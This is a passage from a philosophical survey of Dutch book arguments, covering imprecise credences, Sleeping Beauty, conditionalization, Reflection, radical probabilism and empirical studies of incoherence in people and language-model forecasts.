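Now suppose her credence is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. She may decline A, because some probabilities in the range favour it and others count against it. She may decline B for the same reason, and if she declines both, she misses a certain gain of 5. In terms of prices, accepting B means buying a ticket at 0.40 and accepting A means selling one at 0.60, but she buys only at 0.10 or less and sells only at 0.80 or more. The person who buys at 0.30 and sells at 0.50 would accept A. But she would decline to buy a ticket at 0.35 and then decline to sell one at 0.45, and so miss a certain gain of 0.10. Such a pair of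 offers exists whenever someone's buying price is lower than her selling price.

One reply is that she never turns down a sure gain at any single moment, because bet A alone might lose, and bet B might lose too once she has declined A. This is a good defence if B comes as a surprise. It is weaker in Elga's case, because she knew about both offers and could have planned to take them. She then resembles a person with incomplete preferences, who may make two permissible choices and regret the result.

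Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler holds that Elga hasn't established the principle of sequential choice his argument requires.

It is easy to find a rule that gets Elga's case right. Suppose the agent judges an option by its lowest expected value over the range from 0.1 to 0.8. If she has declined A, B's lowest expected value is −7.5, so she will decline it too. If she has accepted A, keeping it alone has a lowest expected value of −5, while adding B guarantees 5, so she will accept B. At the first offer, she can foresee that accepting A leads to 5 and declining it leads to 0, so she accepts both bets. In his corrections to the paper, Elga cites a 2012 note by Yoaav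 Isaacs on maximizing minimal expected utility.

Her attitude to B depends on whether she already has A, which is sensible because B covers A's losses. But the rule also recommends the usual preferences in Ellsberg's urn, which violate Hammond's conditions on decision trees, so other sequences of choices may still cause her problems. Elga's bets are a problem for an imprecise credence only when combined with a rule that lets her decline each bet in turn. Whether imprecise credences are rational therefore depends on whether some rule handles every sequence acceptably, which one pair of bets can't settle.

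### Sleeping Beauty's prices

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, unlike the cases so far, the offers depend on whether the claims are true. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

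In 2000, Elga argued for 1/3, partly because a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the experiment were repeated many times. David Lewis argued for 1/2 because Beauty always knew she would wake up, so she learns nothing new when she does.

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against a credence of 1/2 in heads. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that loses 15 on heads and gains 15 on tails. At each awakening, she takes a bet that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet looks fair if her credence stays at 1/2. On heads, she loses 5 overall (−15 + 10). On tails, she makes the second bet twice and again loses 5 (15 − 10 − 10). The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than she does, because he can go through the experiment with her, take the same drug, and offer the bet whenever they wake.

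A bookmaker who knows when it is Monday can also make a book against 1/3. He sells Beauty a ticket on heads for 0.50 on Sunday and buys it back for 0.33 on Monday. He needs to know the day because he would lose money if he bought a ticket at both awakenings after tails. Hitchcock dismisses this book because it requires that knowledge, and concludes that 1/3 is right.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb disputed this in 2006, arguing that betting odds and credences differ in this case. Beauty is offered the bet an extra time exactly when it is a losing one. She may reasonably have a credence of 1/2 in heads and still refuse an even bet on it, just as you might refuse to bet on a coin with somebody who doubles the stake whenever you lose.

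Whether Beauty should refuse depends on how she thinks about her choice at the other awakening. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. Her choice today doesn't affect what she does on the other day, so she counts only today's gain or loss. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect, given that one performs it. Beauty can expect to make the same choice both times, so if the coin landed tails, she counts every loss twice.

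Suppose she can buy a ticket on heads that costs x and pays 1. On heads, she gains 1 − x. On tails, she loses x at each awakening, or 2x altogether. If her credence is 1/2 and she follows evidential theory, the fair price satisfies

$$\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12(2x)=0,$$

so x = 1/3. The other combinations work out in the same way:

| Credence in heads on waking | Price under causal theory | Price under evidential theory |
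|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Hitchcock's book works against the price of 1/2. Rachael Briggs found a matching book against the price of 1/5. The Sunday bet gains 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses 20 on heads and gains 5 on tails. The total is again −5 either way. The price of 1/3 is safe because Beauty's totals on heads and on tails then always add up to zero, so they can't both be losses.

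So the Dutch books show that Beauty's price should be 1/3, but they don't determine her credence, because a causal decision theorist can reach that price with a credence of 1/3 and an evidential decision theorist can reach it with a credence of 1/2.

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tries to settle the matter by arguing against causal decision theory. Zhang objects that the theory normally deals with facts that are already fixed, whereas on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made Tuesday's choice. Zhang also objects that if tails led to a hundred awakenings, a causal theorist with a credence of 1/2 would take the losing bet a hundred times. Zhang concludes that evidential decision theory suits the problem better and that 1/2 is therefore correct.

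I think the first complaint is mistaken. Causal theory needs only the assumption that one choice doesn't affect the other, which the drug guarantees. The second is a real problem for someone who combines causal theory with a credence of 1/2. But a causal theorist with a credence of 1/3 already refuses Hitchcock's bet, and with a hundred awakenings after tails, the corresponding credence would be 1/101. Zhang still needs a separate argument that such a theorist is wrong.

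### A seller who predicts the buyer

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) describe a case against causal decision theory that does not involve memory loss. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

The buyer's choice can't change what is in the boxes. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the money. According to causal theory, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys it for $1. But the box he buys contains money only when the seller was wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. He gets back $0.75 on average, for an average loss of $0.25.

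To turn this into a sure loss, the seller visits him the day before, after making her prediction, and offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He foresees that he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays. He could have kept his $0.20 by waiting and buying neither box.

Causal theorists may answer that he is unlucky to face someone who rewards people for being hard to predict. They may also say that he pays the fee because he can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, like the person who paid $1,000 to commit to a coin toss. But his credences don't cause the loss, since they can be coherent and his estimate of the seller's accuracy is correct. He could keep the same credences and avoid the loss by following evidential theory, which values a box at $0.75 if he buys it, so he would buy neither.

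## Do Dutch books govern how beliefs change over time?

The probability axioms constrain a person's credences at one time, but they allow her to have one coherent set today and a quite different one tomorrow for no reason. Most Bayesians therefore add conditionalization, the rule that after learning E, her new credence in A should be her old credence in A given E. David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. In this argument, the bookmaker places some bets before the person learns anything and the rest afterwards.

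### Selling at 0.50 and buying back at 0.70

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.50 in B and 0.50 in A given B, and will soon find out whether B is true. If she learns that B is true, conditionalization requires her to have a credence of 0.50 in A, but she plans to adopt 0.70 instead.

A bookmaker who knows her plan makes two trades with her today. He buys from her a called-off ticket on A given B for 0.50, and he sells her a ticket for 0.10 that pays 0.20 if B is true. Both trades are fair by her present credences. If B turns out to be true, he sells her a ticket on A for 0.70, which is fair by her new credences.

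| What happens | Called-off ticket she sold | Ticket on B | Ticket on A she buys later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | −0.50 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| B and not A | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Not B | 0 | −0.10 | no trade | −0.10 |

Without the ticket on B, she would lose 0.20 if B were true and break even otherwise. With the ticket, she loses the same amount whether or not B is true. In general, this guaranteed loss is her credence in B multiplied by the gap between the credence she plans to have and the one conditionalization requires. If she planned to adopt 0.30 instead of 0.70, the bookmaker would reverse the called-off trade and the later trade on A but still sell her the ticket on B.

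A Dutch book across time has to be a strategy that the bookmaker can settle on at the start, knowing the bettor's plan for changing her beliefs but nothing that she doesn't know. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes someone who buys a ticket on a claim for 0.60, gets evidence that lowers her credence in it to 0.40, and then buys a ticket on its negation for 0.60. She has paid 1.20 for two tickets that together pay 1, yet she has done nothing wrong. The evidence might have raised her credence instead, so no bookmaker could have counted on the profit.

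Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who finds herself at 0.70 without having planned it. It does apply to some people who aren't sure they will carry out their plans. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.90 chance that she will move to 0.70 if B is true. The bookmaker can replace B in his bets with "B is true and she moves to 0.70". Her credence in that claim is 0.45. If her credence in A given that claim is still 0.50, she is certain to lose 0.09.

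*Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) accepts van Fraassen's point and states the rule as a requirement on plans. A person should plan, for each thing she might learn that has a positive probability, to adopt her present credences conditional on it. This requirement is weaker than the textbook rule, which a person also breaks if she abandons a good plan when the evidence arrives.

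### What she might have learned instead

Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that no such strategy works against a person who conditionalizes. Let $E_1,\dots,E_n$ be the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true, and let c be her present credences. After learning $E_i$, she accepts only bets that are fair or favourable by her credences given $E_i$. The expected value of everything she will accept, judged by her present credences, is

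$$\mathrm{E}[\text{bets made today}]+\sum_i c(E_i)\,\mathrm{E}[\text{bets made after learning }E_i\mid E_i].$$

No term is negative, so she can't lose in every case.

The proof fails if the things she might learn overlap. In an example of Gallow's, a room contains an object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and a person gives each a credence of 1/3. A truthful friend tells her that when she enters she will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere, but not both. Conditionalizing on either fact raises her credence in "green sphere" to 1/2. So the bookmaker buys a ticket on "green sphere" from her today for 1/3 and sells it back to her for 1/2 after she has been inside. She loses 1/6 whatever the object is, because she conditionalized.

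The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and a host who knows where the car is opens one of the other two doors to show that the car isn't there. If he opens door 3 and she conditionalizes only on "the car isn't behind door 3", her credence in door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and it would have risen just as much if he had opened door 2. She should conditionalize instead on the fact that he opened door 3. He was certain to open it if the car was behind door 2, but only half likely to if the car was behind door 1, assuming he picks at random when he has a choice. Her credence in door 1 then stays at 1/3.

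The person in the room can do the same by conditionalizing on "I have learned that it is green". Hild and Schoenfield recommend this, which removes the overlap. Gallow replies that people can't always tell what evidence they have. Someone can be disposed to get a headache after eating a certain additive without being able to tell that she has eaten it, and she might likewise be disposed to respond to evidence without being able to tell that she has it. In support, he cites Timothy Williamson's argument that inexact perception produces overlapping evidence.

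If Gallow is right, the Dutch book argument conflicts with the usual form of conditionalization, on which a person's new credences depend only on her old ones and on what she learned. If the friend had told her that she would learn whether the object was green or blue, she should move to 1/2 on learning that it is green. Given the friend's original message, she should not, even though she has the same credences and learns the same thing. But most people can notice what they have just seen or heard, so they can avoid the conflict by describing their evidence in full.

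Another kind of exception may involve conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if this, then that". People's intuitive credences in them sometimes seem to conflict with conditionalization, and therefore to be open to Lewis's Dutch book. McNamara and Zhang argue in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* that these credences may not be open to it.

### Trusting a future self

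In 1984 van Fraassen used a book of the same form to defend a much more surprising principle, which he called Reflection. If $P_0$ is a person's credence now and $P_1$ is her credence at some later time, then

$$P_0\big(A\mid P_1(A)=r\big)=r .$$

An agent should treat her future self as an expert. For example, suppose she expects her credence in rain tomorrow to be 0.60 if the barometer falls and 0.20 if it rises, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her credence today should then be the average, 0.40.

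To make a book against someone who violates Reflection, the bookmaker replaces B in Lewis's trades with "my later credence in A will be r". But people sometimes have excellent reasons to distrust their later credences. Christensen's 1991 example is a drug called LSQ, which gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that her drink contains LSQ, and a credence of 0.01 that she can fly whether or not it does. Reflection requires her current credence that she can fly, given that she will later be 0.99 sure of it, to be 0.99.

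That is terrible advice, but she is open to a Dutch book if she ignores it. The bookmaker buys from her, for 0.01, a ticket that she can fly, with the sale called off unless she becomes 0.99 sure that she can. He also sells her, for 0.49, a ticket that pays 0.98 if she becomes that sure. If the drink is clean, she loses the 0.49. If it contains LSQ, she gains 0.49 on the second ticket, but she then pays 0.99 for a ticket identical to the one she sold for 0.01. She loses 0.98 on that exchange, so her total loss is again 0.49.

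William Talbott's example involves ordinary forgetting instead of drugs. A woman who has just eaten spaghetti is 0.99 sure that she did. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti one night in ten, her credence that she ate it on this date will be 0.10. If she pays 0.99 tonight for a ticket worth 1 if she ate spaghetti, and sells it in a year for 0.10, she loses 0.89. Yet she would be foolish to doubt tonight that she ate spaghetti.

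According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), most philosophers find Reflection implausible. This is awkward for anyone who accepts Lewis's argument, because the Dutch books for Reflection and conditionalization use the same trades and arithmetic. If a sure loss over time is not a fault in the woman with the drink, a defender of conditionalization has to explain why it is a fault in the person who plans to move to 0.70.

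### One person or two?

Christensen argues that no Dutch book made across time reveals irrationality. Suppose one person prices a ticket at 0.50 and another prices it at 0.70. A bookmaker can buy it from the first and sell it to the second, and between them they lose 0.20. Nobody concludes that either is irrational, since they merely disagree. Christensen thinks a person's earlier and later selves can disagree just as innocently. Someone who believes A today and not-A tomorrow has changed their mind, but they would contradict themselves only if they believed both at once.

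In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) objects that a person has to reason and plan over time, so her earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers do. They need not always agree, but she shouldn't adopt a policy for changing her beliefs that makes no sense from her current point of view.

Unlike the disagreeing pair, the person in Lewis's argument has the conditional credence of 0.50 and the plan to move to 0.70 at the same time, before she learns anything, so the conflict isn't only between two selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension here that resembles inconsistency less than a breach of the probability axioms does. She only intends to have the credence of 0.70 and doesn't have it yet. How serious the conflict is seems to depend on whether she endorses the change. Someone who plans to respond to B by adopting 0.70 presumably thinks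 that 0.70 would be the right response. The woman with the drink only predicts that she will be sure she can fly, and she already thinks this would be a mistake.

Christopher Hitchcock looked for the difference in what the bookmaker has to know. In Talbott's case, the bookmaker may need to remember a dinner that his customer has forgotten, which gives him an unfair advantage. But LSQ doesn't affect anyone's memory, so this doesn't explain what is wrong with the Dutch book against the woman with the drink.

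### Seeing the bookmaker coming

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher raised a practical objection that applies to both books. The person who plans to move to 0.70 can foresee the whole sequence of trades. She knows that if she sells the called-off ticket today, she will buy it back later at a higher price, so she declines today's bets and the bookmaker cannot begin the sequence.

This works if he offers the later trade only to people who accepted the earlier ones. But suppose he will offer her a ticket on A for 0.70 whenever B is true, whatever she does today. She knows she will buy it, and by her present credences that purchase has an expected cost of 0.10. Declining today's bets doesn't avoid this cost, and accepting them doesn't worsen her prospects, because they are fair by her present credences. If he adds 0.01 to make them attractive, she accepts them and loses 0.09 for certain. Briggs also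 thinks Levi and Maher are wrong, and finds a reply that Skyrms published in 1993 compelling.

She could instead pay somebody to keep her away from the bookmaker tomorrow, like the person in Hammond's decision trees who pays to commit herself to a coin toss. But paying for protection against one's later choices is not always irrational. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, and the woman with the drink would be wise to hand over her wallet for the evening. So Levi's objection shows how a person might escape the loss, but not whether she is irrational.

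### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs tries to separate the two kinds of case with a test, which is easiest to see with bets made at a single time. Suppose a person has coherent credences but isn't sure that she does. She has a credence of 0.20 that her credences are the incoherent ones from the weather example (0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.80 for "rain or snow"). A bookmaker sells her, for 0.02, a ticket that pays 0.10 if this suspicion is correct. He also makes the usual three weather trades with her at her own prices, to be called off if the suspicion is wrong. If it is correct, she gains 0.08 on the ticket and loses 0.10 on the trades. If it is wrong, she loses the 0.02 she paid for the ticket. She therefore loses 0.02 either way, even though her credences are coherent and she has only admitted that they might not be.

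Briggs calls this self-doubt. To distinguish it from incoherence, we take the bets that the person's actual credences support and ask how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where her credences are different. If they lose in all of them, she is incoherent. The modest person's bets lose only in worlds where she has her actual credences. Her actual prices are coherent, so in a world where her suspicion was true, the three trades at those prices would cancel out and the ticket would gain her 0.08.

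The woman with the drink passes the test too. Suppose the drink is clean, so she makes only the first two trades. If it had contained LSQ and she still couldn't fly, these two trades would have gained her 0.49 on one ticket and 0.01 on the other. Violating Reflection therefore counts as self-doubt. This fits Maher's observation that someone who actually goes through a change like the one LSQ causes violates conditionalization. Someone who violates Reflection only suspects that she will violate conditionalization.

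In assessing Lewis's Dutch book, Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that the person can't be mistaken about her evidence, and so considers only worlds where what the person has learned is true. If the person learns that B is true, she makes all three trades and loses 0.10 in every world where B is true. If she learns that B is false, she makes only the first two and loses 0.10 in every world where B is false. Planning to violate conditionalization therefore counts as incoherent.

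The verdict depends heavily on holding the evidence fixed. If we let B vary, as the test lets the woman's later credences vary, the person who violates conditionalization can also pass the test, because the two trades she makes when B is false would gain her 0.60 in a world where B was true and A was false. Briggs holds the evidence fixed because, on Lewis's assumption, a person can't learn something false. Someone who doubts that evidence should be treated differently from credences will find the verdict less convincing.

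In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Anna Mahtani argues instead that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict, because it classifies some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. She proposes that a Dutch book shows incoherence only if the bettor loses under every interpretation of the claims being bet on. This also blocks the argument for Reflection. We can interpret "I will be 0.99 sure that I can fly" as a truth about somebody else, and the woman with the clean drink then comes out ahead. But Mahtani accepts that her proposal leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds, so it doesn't give Lewis the support that Briggs's test was meant to provide.

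### When to trust a later credence

Briggs derives a version of Reflection, called Qualified Reflection, from the probability axioms and some idealizing assumptions, without using a Dutch book. Suppose a person is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Her later credence in A will be r only if she learns something conditional on which her present credence in A is r. Her present credence in A, given that her later credence will be r, is an average of her present credences conditional on each thing she might learn that would make it r. Each of those is r, so the average must be r too.

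Few people can be certain of their own future good behaviour. When they aren't, they can correct for the error they expect:

$$P_0\big(A\mid P_1(A)=r\big)=r-D_r ,$$

where $D_r$ is the amount by which r is expected to exceed what the evidence supports. For the woman with the drink, this is 0.99 − 0.98, so becoming sure she can fly should have no effect on what she thinks now.

Maher's example of Persi the magician is less extreme. A person is 90 per cent certain that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and if he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so eloquent that she will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 0.90 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he has guessed correctly, so the evidence supports a credence of 0.95. She therefore expects to be overconfident by 0.05, and her present credence in heads, given that she will be certain of it, should be 0.95.

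The correction can also be zero when people would prefer that it weren't. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects to get sound evidence and respond to it sensibly, she should already share her later self's doubts, even though it is tempting to stay confident until the contrary evidence arrives.

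Sometimes it is less clear that the later self is at fault. In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she will keep her genuine memories, but on arrival she will have no way to tell that they are genuine, so her credence that she crossed the mountains will fall from 1 to 1/2. If she goes by the mountains, a bookmaker who travels with her can sell her a ticket on "mountains" for 1 along the way and buy it back for 0.50 after they arrive. If she goes by sea, he can get the ticket from her for nothing along the way and sell it back for 0.50 after they arrive.

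The traveller loses 0.50 whichever route she took, but the bookmaker has to remember which one it was. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that when people's evidence deteriorates, they should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, even if their present evidence no longer supports them. One of his reasons is that dropping such beliefs makes people susceptible to simple Dutch books. On this view, a traveller who crossed the mountains should remain certain that she did, as conditionalization requires, even though her present evidence doesn't support that certainty.

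### Evidence that is never certain

Conditionalization applies only when a person becomes certain of something, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that experience often doesn't provide certainty. Suppose someone glances at a cloth in dim light and her credence that it is red goes from 0.50 to 0.80. She can't conditionalize on "the cloth is red", because she isn't certain of it. It is also hard to treat her as conditionalizing on having had a particular visual experience, because the description of that experience would have to be both certain and detailed enough to explain why she ends up at 0.80 and not at 0.60.

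Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. If experience changes her credences in claims $E_i$, exactly one of which is true, her new credence in any other claim should be

$$P_1(A)=\sum_i P_0(A\mid E_i)\,P_1(E_i).$$

Suppose her credence that the cloth belongs to her neighbour is 0.90 if it is red and 0.20 if it isn't. The glance raises her overall credence that it belongs to her neighbour from 0.55 to 0.76 (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20). Conditionalization is the special case in which one of the claims gets a credence of 1.

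Jeffrey's rule keeps all credences conditional on the $E_i$ unchanged, and a Dutch book can be made against someone who plans to change them. Brad Armendt gave such a Dutch book in 1980. In Skyrms's 1987 version, the person first glances at the cloth and later finds out its colour for certain. Suppose she plans to lower her credence that the cloth is her neighbour's, given that it is red, from 0.90 to 0.70 after the glance. She will then buy a called-off ticket for 0.90 today and sell it for 0.70 if the cloth turns out to be red. Skyrms also proved that people who follow Jeffrey's rule in this situation are safe from Dutch books. Gallow's problem returns if the possible glances all raise her credence in overlapping claims.

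Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of experiences can affect the final credences. Take two claims, each with a credence of 0.50, with a 0.80 probability that they are both true or both false. If one glance raises the first to 0.60 and another then raises the second to 0.60, the first ends up at about 0.62 and the second at 0.60. Reversing the order swaps these results. The two sequences contain different evidence, so this difference need not be a flaw. After the first glance, the second claim is already at 0.56, and a glance that raises it from 0.56 to 0.60 provides less support than one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.60.

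### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey didn't think even this rule was compulsory. He called his position radical probabilism. According to LessWrong's *Radical Probabilism*, it differs from other forms of Bayesianism mainly by rejecting the strong connection between conditional probability and updating. Skyrms and Jeffrey's student Richard Bradley have also written about it, and Abram Demski presented it in a post in August 2020.

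Demski's argument begins with the point that the bookmaker has to know how the person will change her mind. Sometimes she has settled in advance how she will respond to a piece of evidence. For example, she might have decided that if a UFO ever landed in her garden, she would conclude that she was hallucinating. In such cases, her response should leave her conditional credences unchanged. But often she hasn't settled on a response. If she saw a convincing proof of a result that nearly all mathematicians think is false, she might have to think about it before she knew what to conclude. Since neither she nor the bookmaker can say today what she will conclude, he has no strategy against her.

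She may change her mind in ways she can't foresee, but she can't expect her credence to drift in one direction without exposing herself to a sure loss. Suppose her credence in A is 0.30 today and she expects it to average 0.50 tomorrow. Like a trader in logical induction, the bookmaker can buy a ticket on A from her today for 0.30 and sell her, for 0.50, a contract that pays tomorrow's price for the ticket. Tomorrow he sells the ticket back to her at that price, and she has lost 0.20 whatever her new credence is.

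This is Reflection again, stated in terms of averages, and the woman with the drink expects such a drift. Demski answers that a radical probabilist doesn't trust whatever she will believe next. She trusts the next result of a thought process she regards as sound, and thinking under the influence of LSQ isn't such a process. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, he admitted that it didn't, and that it was only what he considered the sensible way to interpret them. So radical probabilism needs a qualification much like Briggs's, but it can't define a sound process as conditionalizing on true evidence, because it allows other ways of changing one's mind.

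### Thinking longer about a proof

Mathematics provides a better reason than uncertain glances do for allowing so much freedom. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.50 in a conjecture on Monday. She spends Tuesday trying to prove it, finds an approach that looks promising, and ends the day with a credence of 0.80. She has made no observation and proved nothing, so there is no obvious proposition to conditionalize on.

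Looking harder for one wouldn't help, because a coherent person would already have a credence of 1 or 0 in any conjecture that can be proved or refuted, as with the digit of π, and conditionalizing can't change that credence.

We could allow her to be uncertain about mathematics and treat "the first three steps work" as evidence. But to plan her response, she would need credences today about every way her thinking might go and what each would show, and working these out may take as long as attempting the proof. Even if her brain follows a fixed rule, there may be no way to tell what the rule will produce without carrying out the calculation. The ban on expected drift still applies. If she thinks a day's work is as likely to take her credence to 0.20 as to 0.80, it should be 0.50 now. If she is confident that the work will take it to 0.80, it should already be close to 0.80.

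The usual limits on what the bookmaker knows are hard to state in such cases. He is allowed to know the agent's present credences but not her future ones or the answer to the question. But if she calculates by a fixed method, her future credences and the answer may both follow from what he already knows, and with a faster computer he could work them out. Logical induction avoids this difficulty by limiting the traders' computing power instead of their information.

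Logical inductors are therefore a worked-out example of radical probabilism, except that their credences obey the axioms only in the limit. Their prices change each day as they compute, often without any new theorem that bears on the claim, and no efficient trader can keep profiting from a foreseeable drift. The self-trust theorems show that the inductor satisfies a form of Reflection in the long run. They apply to the future prices defined by its program, which may differ from what its computer prints tomorrow. If a cosmic ray might corrupt the machine, the inductor has no more reason to trust that output than the woman with the drink has to trust her confidence that she can fly.

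## Does incoherence cost anything in practice?

Experiments can test whether incoherent people and forecasting systems lose money, choose badly or predict badly. The results therefore bear on the sure-loss reading of the Dutch book and on consequentialist arguments for coherence. Ramsey and Armendt thought that incoherent credences are contradictory, and experiments can't settle whether this inconsistency reading is right, because a contradiction is still a contradiction even if it never harms anyone.

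### People who trade against themselves

If incoherence costs people money, psychologists should have documented cases of it. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature for such cases in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). They found 107 articles that mention money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity, but none showed that anyone had repeatedly exploited a person with circular preferences.

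They had more luck with preference reversals, in which a person ranks two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks. A well-known pair of bets comes from an experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran in 1971:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The bets are worth $3.86 and $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first, but they put a higher price on the second.

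Suppose a woman would rather play the safer of two bets like these, but sets a selling price of $3 for it and $5 for the riskier one. An experimenter sells her the riskier bet for $5, lets her swap it for the safer one, and buys that from her for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with. This assumes that she will pay $5 for the riskier bet, although $5 was her selling price.

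Out of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, Arkes and his co-authors found only four that tested whether the reversals cost people money. In these four, the experimenters traded against their subjects, who mostly learned quickly to avoid losses. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the rate of reversals started at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5 per cent after nine. Chu and Chu (1990) counted 55 reversals in one group before trading and 1 after three trades. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of 54 participants still reversed after three rounds. In Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), reversals were already uncommon and became no rarer, but their average cost fell by 39 per cent.

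Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence is costly, and that people learn to avoid the cost where there is one. The second claim has better support. The other 1,032 articles didn't measure costs, so they can't show that there were none. The learning may depend on somebody making the losses obvious. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) ran six rounds with real money but didn't trade against participants, and preference reversals became no less frequent. Reversals did decline, though, in several other experiments without such trading. All of these studies are about preferences among lotteries, so they are only indirect evidence about credences.

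A reviewer suggested to Arkes and colleagues that incoherence is costly, since financial markets employ many professionals to look for other people's mistakes. Arkes and colleagues replied that a costly pattern in prices need not involve incoherence, and gave the example of stock returns that vary with the weather. Someone who buys shares because the sun is shining may lose money while having coherent credences. Even a riskless profit from a price difference between two markets may not show incoherence, because the prices may come from two groups of coherent people who disagree with each other, like Christensen's two bettors.

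### A coherent disaster

Arkes and colleagues also point out that coherent beliefs can be much more harmful than incoherent ones. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 per cent sure that it does, is coherent. They cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because the South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and didn't introduce a timely treatment programme. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1 per cent sure that it doesn't is incoherent, but would have supported treatment.

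We can quantify the comparison with the guaranteed-loss measure and the Brier score, taking it as given that HIV causes AIDS. The third row shows the coherent credences nearest to those in the second row.

| Credence that HIV causes AIDS | Credence that it doesn't | Largest guaranteed loss per unit staked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.9602 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.00010 |
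| 0.9945 | 0.0055 | 0 | 0.00006 |

Repairing the incoherence improves the Brier score by 0.00004, while getting the medical facts right improves it by 1.96. Accuracy dominance guarantees only the first improvement, which is very small when the incoherence is small because it is a squared distance.

### Fifteen language models

Language models are easier to test, because a researcher can ask the same model many related questions in separate sessions, where it can't see its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar did this with 100 stock-days, drawing 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each. For each stock-day, they showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. Four ranges of return, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, combine to give 14 events, excluding the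 impossible and certain ones. The researchers then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee if the answers were betting prices. Nobody can place these bets, so the profits measure incoherence rather than actual losses.

All 15 models were incoherent, but by very different amounts. The least incoherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Its guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6 of them. Rounding can't explain these profits, since rounding answers to four decimal places produces a profit of at most 0.00005. The most incoherent was Mistral Small 3.2, which allowed an average of 0.199, or nearly 20 cents for every dollar staked.

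Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes incoherence worse. When they added questions about how two stocks would move together, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both. In the linked sets, but not the dispersed ones, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events. The linked sets allowed about 0.001 more profit, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002. A linked set contains one more equation for the answers to break, so the extra profit doesn't show that the model reasoned worse about it. The results do mean that a few isolated questions will underestimate how incoherent a forecaster is.

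Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, increasing incoherence as much as tenfold. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a mention of having had coffee or of a phone battery at 70 per cent. The notes that increased incoherence most expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Each note stayed the same for all 14 questions, so a model could have treated it as evidence and remained coherent. But if a mention of 70 per cent pulls the answers for both an event and its complement towards 0.70, they will add up to more than 1. A real news headline about the company also increased incoherence, although a forecaster might well want to see it.

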